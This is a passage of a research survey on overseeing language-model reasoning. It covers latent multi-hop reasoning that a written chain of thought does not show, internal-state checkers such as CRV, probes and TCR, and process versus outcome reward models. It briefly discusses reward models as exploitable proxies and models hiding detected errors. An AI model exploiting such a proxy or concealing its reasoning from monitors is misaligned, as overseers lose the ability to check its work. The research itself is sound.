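| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
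| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. The results for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts followed by the irrelevant numbers 1 to 300. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. The extra tokens apparently let the network do more computation, so even visible text can support reasoning that a reader cannot find in it. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because its reasoning mode can't be switched off. Greenblatt had to discourage reasoning through the prompt and counted any response that returned it as wrong.

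Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated the material, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the limit again in 2026. Subramani tested it on 24 informal prompts in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* and estimated its limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one group of prompts, the model had to identify the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named, count the letters in the surname, and find the element with that atomic number. It had to reply with only the element's name. In longer versions, it also had to identify Belgrade from a description.

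| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube's farthest-downstream capital | 70% | 0% |
| The same capital, with the river identified from Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm identified as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts at one question, so the table is better evidence of a large gap between the models than of an exact number of hops. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* found a similar gap on a separate lookup test, where GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra answered perfectly with up to ten hops.

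One possible reason is recurrent depth, an architecture that runs some layers more than once, as in the small looped model. Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers and lets it pass back far more information than one written token can hold. Looping would then be a built-in counterpart to back-patching, though this remains a hypothesis. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"* (Kahn, 2026) describes worries that the design makes reasoning more opaque, as well as a commitment by OpenAI's chief scientist to keep the chain of thought interpretable. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* questions whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought.

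Models are also doing more without written reasoning on other tasks. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that GPT-5.5, without writing out its reasoning, could answer questions that take people about three minutes half the time, and that the length of question models could answer this way had doubled roughly every year since 2019. They think three minutes' worth of reasoning might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction, but probably not to make complex long-term plans.

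### Errors with no step to mark

Suppose a model writes that the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" was Linda McCartney. A step checker can mark the sentence as false, but it cannot determine whether the model misidentified the performer as Paul McCartney or correctly identified John Lennon and then retrieved the wrong spouse. Because the model did not write down who the performer was, both mistakes would produce the same sentence, and no reader could locate the error from the text alone.

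Asking about each hop separately can reveal a missing fact, but it would not explain the failures Biran and colleagues studied, because in all of them the model could answer each hop on its own. Comparing shorter and longer versions of a question, as in the Belgrade example, shows which added hop tends to cause errors, but not which hop failed in a particular answer.

An overseer can also require the model to write the bridge entity before it answers. A checker can then mark the hop as a step, and the model's lower layers can use the result. An explanation requested after the answer is less useful, because a model could name John Lennon correctly without having used him. Once the answer is written, the remaining evidence is inside the network, where tools such as attribution graphs can sometimes recover the steps the model took. Failing to find the bridge entity there proves little, because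 Patchscopes missed it in 25% to 54% of the cases that the models in *Hopping Too Late* answered correctly.

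## Reading a step's correctness from the model's internal computation

Researchers can label each step a model writes as right or wrong, then test whether the model's activations differ between right and wrong steps. A checker that uses such a difference might catch the plausible-looking errors that text-based checkers often miss.

### How CRV works

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, present Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). The team, from Meta and the University of Edinburgh, designed it for developers who have full access to a model and want to know why it fails. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in four stages:

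1. They replace the MLP in every layer with a transcoder, a network trained to give the same output as the MLP from the same input. Each transcoder has 131,072 internal features but lets only 128 be active for any one token. With so few active, researchers can often tell what a feature responds to, such as multiplication.
2. For each written step, they build an attribution graph, a map of which parts of the computation influenced which others. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the likeliest next tokens. The software starts from the output at the step's last token and traces the strongest influences backwards.
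3. They keep the nodes and links that account for most of the influence on the output (80%, for example) and summarise them in a fixed list of numbers. Some of these structural features describe the output, such as its entropy. Others describe how strongly the transcoder features activate and in which layers, or the shape of the graph, such as how densely its nodes are linked.
4. A classifier learns to predict from this list whether the step is right. It adds up many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones.

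The steps came from three tasks: evaluating true-or-false expressions, evaluating arithmetic expressions, and solving GSM8K word problems. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled each step as correct or incorrect. For the two expression tasks, a program also checked whether the expression still had the right value after each step, and the team kept only the steps on which both methods agreed. When people labeled about 700 steps from these two tasks, they agreed with Llama's labels on 84%. Most disagreements concerned steps that followed an earlier error, so the team discarded everything after the first wrong step in each trace.

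### What the scores mean

The main measure is AUROC, the percent chance that a checker rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. Many papers use a scale from 0 to 1 instead, so 95 becomes 0.95.

| Task | Wrong steps in the data | CRV | Best of nine baselines | Linear probe | Right steps CRV flags when it catches 95% of errors |
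|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 | 52.91 | 79.17% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 | 54.22 | 37.09% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 | 55.86 | 79.61% |

CRV had the highest AUROC on all three tasks. It was trained on labeled examples from the same task, whereas the best baseline on each task used only the model's output scores and no training.

The last column shows that CRV is far from a usable alarm. Among 1,000 GSM8K steps, about 66 would be wrong. To catch 63 of them, CRV would also flag about 744 of the 934 correct steps. Roughly one in 13 flagged steps would be wrong, compared with one in 15 steps picked at random. CRV does much better on arithmetic, but most of its alarms would still be false because wrong steps are so rare there.

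CRV also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a transcoder for every layer and a new graph for every step. Zhao and colleagues present it as a scientific instrument and do not propose it for routine monitoring.

On arithmetic, the features that describe the graph's shape matter less than those that describe activation and influence. AUROC fell from 92.47 to 90.89 without the shape features, and to 88.31 without the activation and influence features.

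CRV normally builds the graph at the last token of the step it is judging. Zhao and colleagues also tried building it at the last token of the previous step. AUROC fell to 85.95 on arithmetic but stayed about the same on GSM8K, at 70.32. This suggests that most of what CRV detects on GSM8K is present before the model writes the step. CRV may be detecting a plan that is already wrong, or simply that the next step is hard.

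The classifiers did not transfer well between tasks. The one trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the best untrained baseline's 62.55, and the one trained on true-or-false expressions scored 44.37, worse than guessing. Of the six transfers, only the one from arithmetic to true-or-false expressions beat the best baseline. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of task have different internal patterns. A developer would therefore need labeled errors from each new task, which are hard to get for open-ended work.

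### Two corrected steps

Because a transcoder feature often has a recognisable meaning, a researcher can change one and see whether the model's next step changes. In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98, and answered 105. CRV flagged the second step. Zhao and colleagues traced the flag to an unusually active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to that point and held the feature at zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

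In the other case, the expression was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1, giving −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and answered −41.

Zhao and colleagues show only these two corrections. They don't report how many attempts failed or what happened when they changed an unrelated feature. The two cases are good evidence that these features helped determine which operation the model chose. They are weaker evidence that the overall patterns CRV's classifier uses cause errors, because a person chose each feature and how to change it.

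### Competing attention heads in long tasks

*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger intervention study, examines what happens when a task requires more steps than the model's training examples did but the same method. Four open models wrote out their reasoning steps, or hops, in a chain of thought as they worked on seven tasks of adjustable length, including multiplying long numbers, joining the last letters of words and counting objects.

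Accuracy fell as the tasks grew longer. Each task had about 5 to 10 types of error, but one or two usually caused most of the fall. In a puzzle that required Qwen2.5-7B to track 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. Other types of error hardly became more common with length. The simple compounding formula, which gives every step the same risk, would not capture this pattern.

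Li and colleagues then examined the network at the tokens where these errors occurred. They focused on attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 of them. To measure a head's effect, they set its output to zero and recorded how the next-token probabilities changed.

In their account, heads in the later layers write candidate answers into the hidden state. Six of the ten most important of these heads were the same for right and wrong predictions, and when the model was wrong, the two heads they inspected most closely still ranked the right token among their top candidates. Heads in the earlier layers determine which candidate the model outputs. Apart from a few that every prediction depends on, the early heads that supported right predictions were almost entirely different from those that supported wrong ones. An error happens when the early heads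 supporting a wrong answer outweigh those supporting the right one.

Switching off one head from the second group should therefore correct the model's wrong answers, and it often did. In the name-tracking puzzle, switching off any one of four such heads raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6 in cases where the model had been wrong. The corrected predictions depended on almost the same early heads as predictions that were already right.

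To use this while a model is generating text, Li and colleagues built Test-time Correction of Reasoning (TCR). When the entropy of the next token passes a fixed threshold, a small language model picks three heads from a list of 8 to 10. TCR switches off each head in turn and chooses the token by a vote among the three resulting predictions. The table shows average accuracy over the seven tasks.

| Model | No intervention | TCR | TCR told exactly where the errors are |
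|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

The results in the last column depend on knowing where the errors are, which no one knows in practice, but they show how much a better detector would help. For Qwen2.5-7B, this knowledge nearly tripled the gain. It does not help a model that has no working method for reaching the answer. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 0% on long multiplication in all three conditions.

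TCR transferred better than CRV's classifiers. The small model that picks the heads was trained on errors from only five of the seven tasks, but accuracy on the other two rose in seven of the eight combinations of task and model. Each task had only 100 test questions, so some of these gains could be due to chance. The difference between the methods may also arise because CRV's features come from the MLP layers, while TCR's list contains attention heads chosen because they caused several types of error.

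### A probe that scores 95 and a probe near chance

CRV's results suggest that a simple linear probe is almost useless for judging whether a step is correct, but Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report that one works well on whole traces. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the last token of each trace, using 100 competition maths problems from MATH. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of about 95. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the same model averaged 4.87 after right answers and 4.55 after wrong ones.

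In one published example, the model had to work out how much milk a farmer collects in a week. It found the daily total of 260 litres, multiplied it by 30 instead of 7, and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The probe gave the trace a 93% chance of being wrong. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models internally detect their own errors but hide them.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the choice of model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the CRV study, the whole-trace probe scored 70 in cross-validation and 81 on new problems. Both scores are still far above the step probe's 53 to 56.

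The gap is unlikely to arise only because single steps are harder to judge than whole traces, since other probes do well on steps. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on individual steps by the same Llama model and got AUROCs of about 82 to 88 with three of their four methods. They used different questions and kept the steps after the first error, so their scores are not directly comparable with CRV's.

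Very few of the steps in the CRV data are wrong, about 250 of 126,624 in the true-or-false task. AUROC doesn't depend on this balance, but a probe may learn badly from so few wrong examples. The labels clearly contained enough information to learn from, because the same type of linear classifier scored between 73.8 and 89.5 when Zhao and colleagues trained it on their graph features with the same labels. Imbalance may have hurt the probe more than it hurt that classifier, since the probe had to fit 4,096 numbers per step.

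The probe was also a weak test of whether the network represents errors. It used the hidden state averaged over the step, from whichever layer worked best on a small validation set. For GSM8K and the true-or-false task, that was layer 0, where the network has only looked up each token's embedding. The near-chance scores on those two tasks therefore provide little evidence about whether later layers represent errors.

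**Problem difficulty.** A probe can predict failure by recognising that a problem is hard, without detecting anything about the attempt. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) tested how well difficulty alone predicts correctness on 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. He scored each solution by the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. This score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 87.3, even though it used no information from the solution itself.

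The explanation follows from how AUROC works. It compares pairs of traces, one right and one wrong, and a pair can come from the same problem or from different ones. If λ is the share of pairs from the same problem, then

AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems.

The score of 95 comes from a test with one trace per problem. In such a test, λ is zero, and the result can't show whether the probe detects anything about the attempt.

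Bulut also rebuilt an earlier probe that predicted success from the first four tokens of a trace. It scored 84.9 across problems, close to the published figure, but only 49.6 among attempts at the same problem, which is no better than guessing. He did not rebuild the probe by Yuan and colleagues, which uses the whole trace and so has more information.

Yuan and colleagues sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces on the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, 18 problems had both kinds, and the wrong traces scored higher by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 65, whereas an AUROC of 95 would need a difference of about 2.3 standard deviations. The probe was also poor at choosing among 12 attempts at the same problem. Its choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75%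 for a majority vote.

Problem difficulty therefore probably accounts for much of the probe's score of 95, although the probe also seems to detect something about the attempt. Some of the rest may come from solutions that were cut off, because the researchers limited chains of thought to 512 tokens. A probe at the last token could easily tell an unfinished solution from a finished one. Reasoning ability does not easily explain why their 72-billion-parameter model, on which the probe scored highest, solved only 33% of the problems while the 14-billion-parameter model solved 65%.

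The same problem affects tests on single steps. Suppose a model writes 100 traces of five steps, 20 of them go wrong at step 3, and the researchers discard the steps after the error. This leaves 440 right steps and 20 wrong ones. A score based only on which 20 problems the model fails would rank every wrong step above the 400 right steps in the correct traces and level with the 40 right steps in the failed ones. Its AUROC would be about 95, although it could not identify the wrong step in any trace. CRV stayed clearly ahead of the baselines on arithmetic expressions of the same length, which partly addresses this problem. A stronger test would compare steps within the same trace, but neither Zhao and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues report one.

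Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the probe's signal to improve answers, and mostly failed. Blending hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt in equal parts cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to 0%. They take this to mean the signal reflects the quality of the reasoning but doesn't control it. Their conclusion is compatible with TCR's success, because TCR changed one head at one token, while they overwrote much more of the network's state.

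### From detecting an error to finding the step

To find where a trace went wrong, an overseer needs more than a detector with a good AUROC. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) describes a detector that treats the trace as a path through hidden-state space and looks for a sudden move away from the region that correct steps occupy. One version, the "teacher", calculates that region from the labels of the trace it is judging, so it can't be used on new traces. The "student" learns to imitate the teacher from hidden states alone.

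| Method | AUROC for steps, ProcessBench | First error found, ProcessBench | First error found, PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (needs the labels) | 91.0 | 68.7% | 88.4% |
| Student | 75.0 | 34.4% | 92.9% |
| Linear probe | 67.8 | 24.4% | 68.8% |
| Token entropy | 57.1 | 46.3% | 43.8% |

Alvarez and Baheri say that both versions outperform the baselines on familiar data. On ProcessBench, however, the student found fewer first errors than plain token entropy did, even though it was much better at separating right steps from wrong ones. The researchers counted every step after the first error as wrong, so a detector can separate the steps well by flagging the later ones, even if it misses where the errors began.

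The student scored about 94 on steps from the model it was trained on, but between 33 and 59 on steps from other models.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for a step closer to the decisive one. They had Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters continue their own failed traces from many points to estimate the chance of success from each. The target was the first step from which the estimated chance stayed at or below 10%. In their example, a model sets up a valid approach, makes a sign error and then develops the wrong result, so the target is the step with the sign error.

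This point came at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. Zhu and colleagues found that most errors began in the first 30%. The models and methods differ, and the 70% and 75% figures leave out problems that the model had almost no chance of solving from the start. But one would expect this contrast if models can often still recover for some time after a first error.

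No single probe located the target better than a rule that ignores the hidden states and always guesses the same fraction of the trace's length. With the smaller model, a probe trained for the task never beat this rule in 10 runs. An average of five such probes beat it under one of two training settings, so the hidden states may contain some information about the target's location. Subhnil and colleagues think the main obstacle is noise in the targets, which they estimated from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point.

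Their probe for whole traces scored 81 on both models, against 77 or 78 for a classifier that used only surface features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work. They had decided in advance that a probe needed a lead of at least five points before they would say it used information from the hidden states, and this lead was smaller.

The same probe did worst on the failures an overseer would most want to trace, those that became unrecoverable partway through. On the larger model, it rated 81% of these traces as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of failed traces that the model could still have rescued at every point tested.

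## Human labels for every step: the 2022 and 2023 maths experiments

Probes rarely find the exact step where a trace went wrong, so overseers still depend mainly on checking the written steps or the final answer. In 2022 and 2023, two teams compared these two checks as sources of training feedback on maths problems, with people labeling individual steps.

### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

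At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used the grade-school problems in GSM8K. They started with a 70-billion-parameter language model and trained it in three main ways:

- In imitation, the model learned to reproduce solutions that people had written. This is process feedback, because a person supplied every step.
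- In answer-only reinforcement learning (RL), the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers kept solutions that reached the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. The model began with only five worked examples in its prompt, or from the imitation-trained version.
- In RL from a reward model, an ORM or a PRM chose what the model learned from. The ORM picked the best of 96 whole solutions, and the PRM picked the best of 96 candidates for each next step.

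The ORM learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. For the PRM, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. A major mistake was a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Because there were so few labels, the team started the PRM from the trained ORM, so the PRM learned from both kinds of feedback.

At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The final answer came from either a simple majority vote or a vote that gave more weight to solutions a reward model scored higher. Final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step. People measured it by reading 200 right-answer solutions per model.

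| Training | Answer chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (five examples in prompt) | Majority vote | 41.5% | Not measured |
| Answer-only RL | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then answer-only RL | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| None (five examples in prompt) | ORM | 27.8% | Not measured |
| Answer-only RL | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
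| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then answer-only RL | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| RL from the ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then RL from the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then RL from the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

### Similar answers, different reasoning

With a majority vote, answer-only RL and imitation had almost the same final-answer error (23.5% and 22.3%). Answer-only RL used only the few tokens of each final answer as human input, while imitation used hundreds of tokens per problem. But answer-only RL had a much higher trace error, at 19.8% against 11.4% for imitation.

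The size of that gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Both raters found an error in 7.9% of the solutions from answer-only RL and 4.8% of those from imitation. At least one rater found an error in 31.7% and 18.0%, respectively.

One problem shows how a solution can reach the correct final answer despite a faulty step. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? A model trained with answer-only RL calculated 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", and doubled the 6 to get the right answer, 12. The middle sentence is nonsense, but the training didn't discourage it because only the final answer affected the reward.

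In grade-school maths, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers removes most errors that change the answer. It leaves other errors in place, and training on every solution with a right answer can even reinforce them. Training by imitation gives the model correct reasoning to copy, so it produces fewer solutions that reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning.

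### An outcome-trained model that checks steps

The ORM was trained only on labels for whether each solution ended correctly. Its predictions nevertheless agreed more often with people's step labels (85%) than with the outcome labels it had trained on (77%).

Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognise correct steps because that is easier than working out the final answer internally. Early steps, where a solution may be sound so far but fail later, could explain part of the difference, but the result was similar when they looked only at the last step. The ORM also cut the imitation model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. That measure counts only solutions with the right answer, so the ORM must have been responding to something besides the answer.

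This also made the ORM a better training signal than the answer key. The model that started from five examples had a trace error of 12.4% when trained on all solutions with right answers, but 5.5% when trained on the ORM's choices. The researchers warn that the effect may be specific to maths, where wrong reasoning seldom reaches the right answer. The effect may also weaken on harder maths problems, since ProcessBench's experts later found errors in about half of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers.

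### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4, before its training on human feedback), a harder set of problems (MATH) and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems.

Labelers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. They knew the correct final answer but did not see a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method. A positive step had to be correct, reasonable, easy to verify and helpful. A neutral step met the first three conditions but made no progress. Everything else was negative, so a labeler could mark a correct step negative because it seemed unreasonable or was hard to verify. The first negative step is therefore not always the first incorrect step.

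In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, people compared several options for each step and could write their own if all were bad, which was slow and repetitive. In the second phase, they read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues had them stop there to limit the work, since anyone who judges a solution without an answer key has to look for its first mistake anyway. They also wanted to keep the comparison with outcome feedback simple. Both kinds of feedback give the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one, step feedback adds only the location of the first mistake.

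To avoid wasting labelers' time on obvious errors, the team showed them "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, the ones the current PRM scored highest despite a wrong final answer. The PRM had misjudged at least one step in each, so labeling them was likely to be informative. In each of ten rounds, the PRM scored new solutions and was then retrained on the resulting labels. In a later test with smaller models, a similar selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection.

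This method limits PRM800K's usefulness for research on flawed reasoning. Only 14% of the labeled solutions reached a correct answer, so the dataset can include few flawed traces with a correct answer.

### Choosing the best of many solutions

To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the PRM's estimates of the probability that each step is correct:

solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

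One problem in their labelling interface concerns a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The numerator, x, satisfies 5x = 2(3x − 7), which gives x = 14. Suppose a model writes three solutions, two of which wrongly expand the right-hand side to 6x − 7. With invented step scores, the result might be:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
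| A | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.93 | 14 |
| B | 0.99, 0.98, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.17 | 7 |
| C | 0.98, 0.97, 0.30, 0.95 | 0.27 | 7 |

A majority vote would choose 7. Best-of-N selection takes the highest-scoring of N solutions, here A with N = 3, which is correct. Because a solution's score is the product of its step scores, one low step score is enough to make the whole score low. Multiplying also slightly penalises longer solutions, since twelve steps at 0.97 each give a product of 0.69. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, but it made little difference to the results (77.6% against 78.2% for the product).

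For the main test, the model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The conference version, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), gives the accuracy of all three selection methods. The second row of the table covers recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions per question.

| Test | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MATH problems | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
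| 234 exam questions | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM's lead over the ORM grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the ORM, but not the PRM, became slightly less accurate as the number rose, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the ORM could score too highly.

In one hand-picked success, the task was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The model solved it in about 0.1% of attempts, or roughly two of the 1,860, and the PRM ranked a correct solution first. The PRM also made mistakes. In another problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The PRM accepted a step that counted five ways for the bags to end up with their original colours, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour he received.

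### The controlled comparison

The PRM's 5.8-point lead over the ORM on MATH does not isolate the effect of step labels. The PRM learned from selected, mostly wrong solutions, while the ORM learned from a random sample about ten times as large. For the ORM, solutions that reached a correct answer through flawed reasoning were also labelled as good.

Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute. Paying people to label enough new data would have cost too much, so the large PRM took their place. The team trained three kinds of small reward model on identical solutions:

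- The first learned from the large PRM's step labels, up to the first step it rejected.
- The second learned from one label per solution, which was "correct" only if the large PRM accepted every step.
- The third learned from one label per solution, based on the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second and answer labels third. The gap between second and third shows the harm of counting flawed traces with a correct answer as good. The large PRM also supplied the step labels, so their lead over whole-solution labels shows the value of knowing where the mistake is.

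The paper presents these results only as a chart. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates from it that a model trained on step labels scores about 8 points higher than an outcome-trained model, which scores 52%. It also estimates that matching this gain would take about eight times as much pretraining compute, but that figure is very rough because it assumes a steady trend between just two model sizes.

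Lightman and colleagues explain the advantage by credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a solution caused the result. If a ten-step solution fails at step 7, an outcome label marks the whole solution as wrong, and the error could be in any of the ten steps. Step labels mark the first six as correct and the seventh as wrong. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so learning that another one is wrong has little value.

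"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes the difference from DeepMind's result mostly to scale. In its small-scale chart, a small amount of step feedback performs about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback, and step feedback pulls ahead as the amount grows. DeepMind had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, about 2% of the number in PRM800K, and its problems were easier.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) challenge the idea that outcome feedback is inherently much weaker than feedback on each step. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, they prove that if the training data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from outcome feedback requires more data by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. They conclude that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms. The factor could still be large, however. If it were the square of the number of steps, learning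 from outcomes on 20-step solutions could require up to 400 times as much data.

### The safety argument and what the experiment left out

Lightman and colleagues also consider step feedback safer. It rewards reasoning that people have approved, whereas outcome feedback uses results as a proxy for good behaviour, and a model may learn to exploit the proxy. They expect step feedback to produce reasoning that people can follow more easily. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. In their experiments, step feedback was more accurate than outcome feedback, which they call a "negative alignment tax". They hope this will encourage developers to use step feedback.

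The experiment supports the accuracy claim much better than the safety claim. The model that wrote the solutions never changed, and the reward models only chose among its samples. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes step feedback as directly training a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse, but this study did not train a model that way. RL would be a harder test, because a model can learn to write bad steps that the PRM accepts. DeepMind used a PRM for RL and found no advantage over the ORM, though it had few step labels.

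The OpenAI team also graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. Their results therefore don't show whether the PRM's choices contained fewer wrong steps, which DeepMind had measured.

Some of the MATH problems may have been in GPT-4's training data. The team removed copies from the extra maths text they used, but could not rule out reworded versions online. They expect any such contamination to help all the selection methods about equally. The PRM also led on exams that came out after the team had compiled the pretraining data, which supports this. The exams included 105 chemistry and physics questions, so the PRM's skill extended a little beyond pure maths. The researchers say they don't know how far the result applies elsewhere.

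Labelling also takes a lot of time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* assumes five seconds per label, and at that rate 800,000 labels would take about 1,100 hours. Many steps in competition maths need much longer than five seconds.

### Reception and the move away from human labels

Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) told CNBC that he doubted the method alone would do much to reduce false output in real use. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute welcomed the work but pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed basic details of the data behind GPT-4.

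Fortune (2023) objected that human approval could suppress new ideas. Its example was Move 37, played by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Experts thought the move was illogical, but it turned out to be brilliant. A human grading each move would probably have rejected it. The problem is less severe in maths, where a person can often check the logic of a surprising step. But PRM800K's instructions allowed labelers to reject correct steps that looked unreasonable, so the objection partly applies there too.

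Later developers mostly turned to cheaper feedback. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) attributes the growth of automated feedback to the cost of human annotation. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes methods that derive step labels automatically from final answers. It also describes methods, such as the one behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, that use fixed rules to reward right answers.

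Training on outcome labels can also produce a strong step checker, as the results from DeepMind's ORM had suggested. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write an analysis of a solution, then give a verdict on each step and on the whole solution. They rewarded only the verdict on the whole solution. After training on 3,200 solutions, the model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM that Zheng and colleagues had trained on PRM800K.

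The newer model had other advantages, including the ability to reason before judging, and it scored 60.3 before this training. But the training added 25 points without using any step labels. Fan and colleagues argue that checking steps helps the model judge the whole solution, so the reward strengthens both skills. Their analysis implies a weaker effect when a model can guess the outcome without checking the steps, or when success does not depend mostly on correct steps.

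## Step rewards worked out from final answers

Human step labels are expensive, but many maths problems have known answers. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used those answers to label individual steps without human graders.

### Labels from sampled continuations

To label a step, the method keeps the solution up to and including that step and has a model finish it N times. A program then compares each final answer with the known one. If k of the N answers match, the step gets one of two labels:

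soft label = k / N

hard label = 1 if k is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

Suppose N = 8 and three continuations reach the right answer. The soft label is 3/8 and the hard label is 1. Researchers call these Monte Carlo labels, after the term for estimating a quantity by random sampling.

The soft label estimates the continuation value. That is what Wang and colleagues intended, since they define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. But a step can be false and still have a high continuation value, or true and have a low one:

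- In the calendar problem, the model still had a 70% chance of success after claiming that 91 is prime. With eight continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁸, or more than 99.99%. The hard label would almost certainly mark the false step as good.
- Suppose a true step in an Olympiad solution leaves the model with a 5% chance of success. All eight continuations then fail with probability 0.95⁸, about 66%, so the hard label would usually mark the true step as bad.

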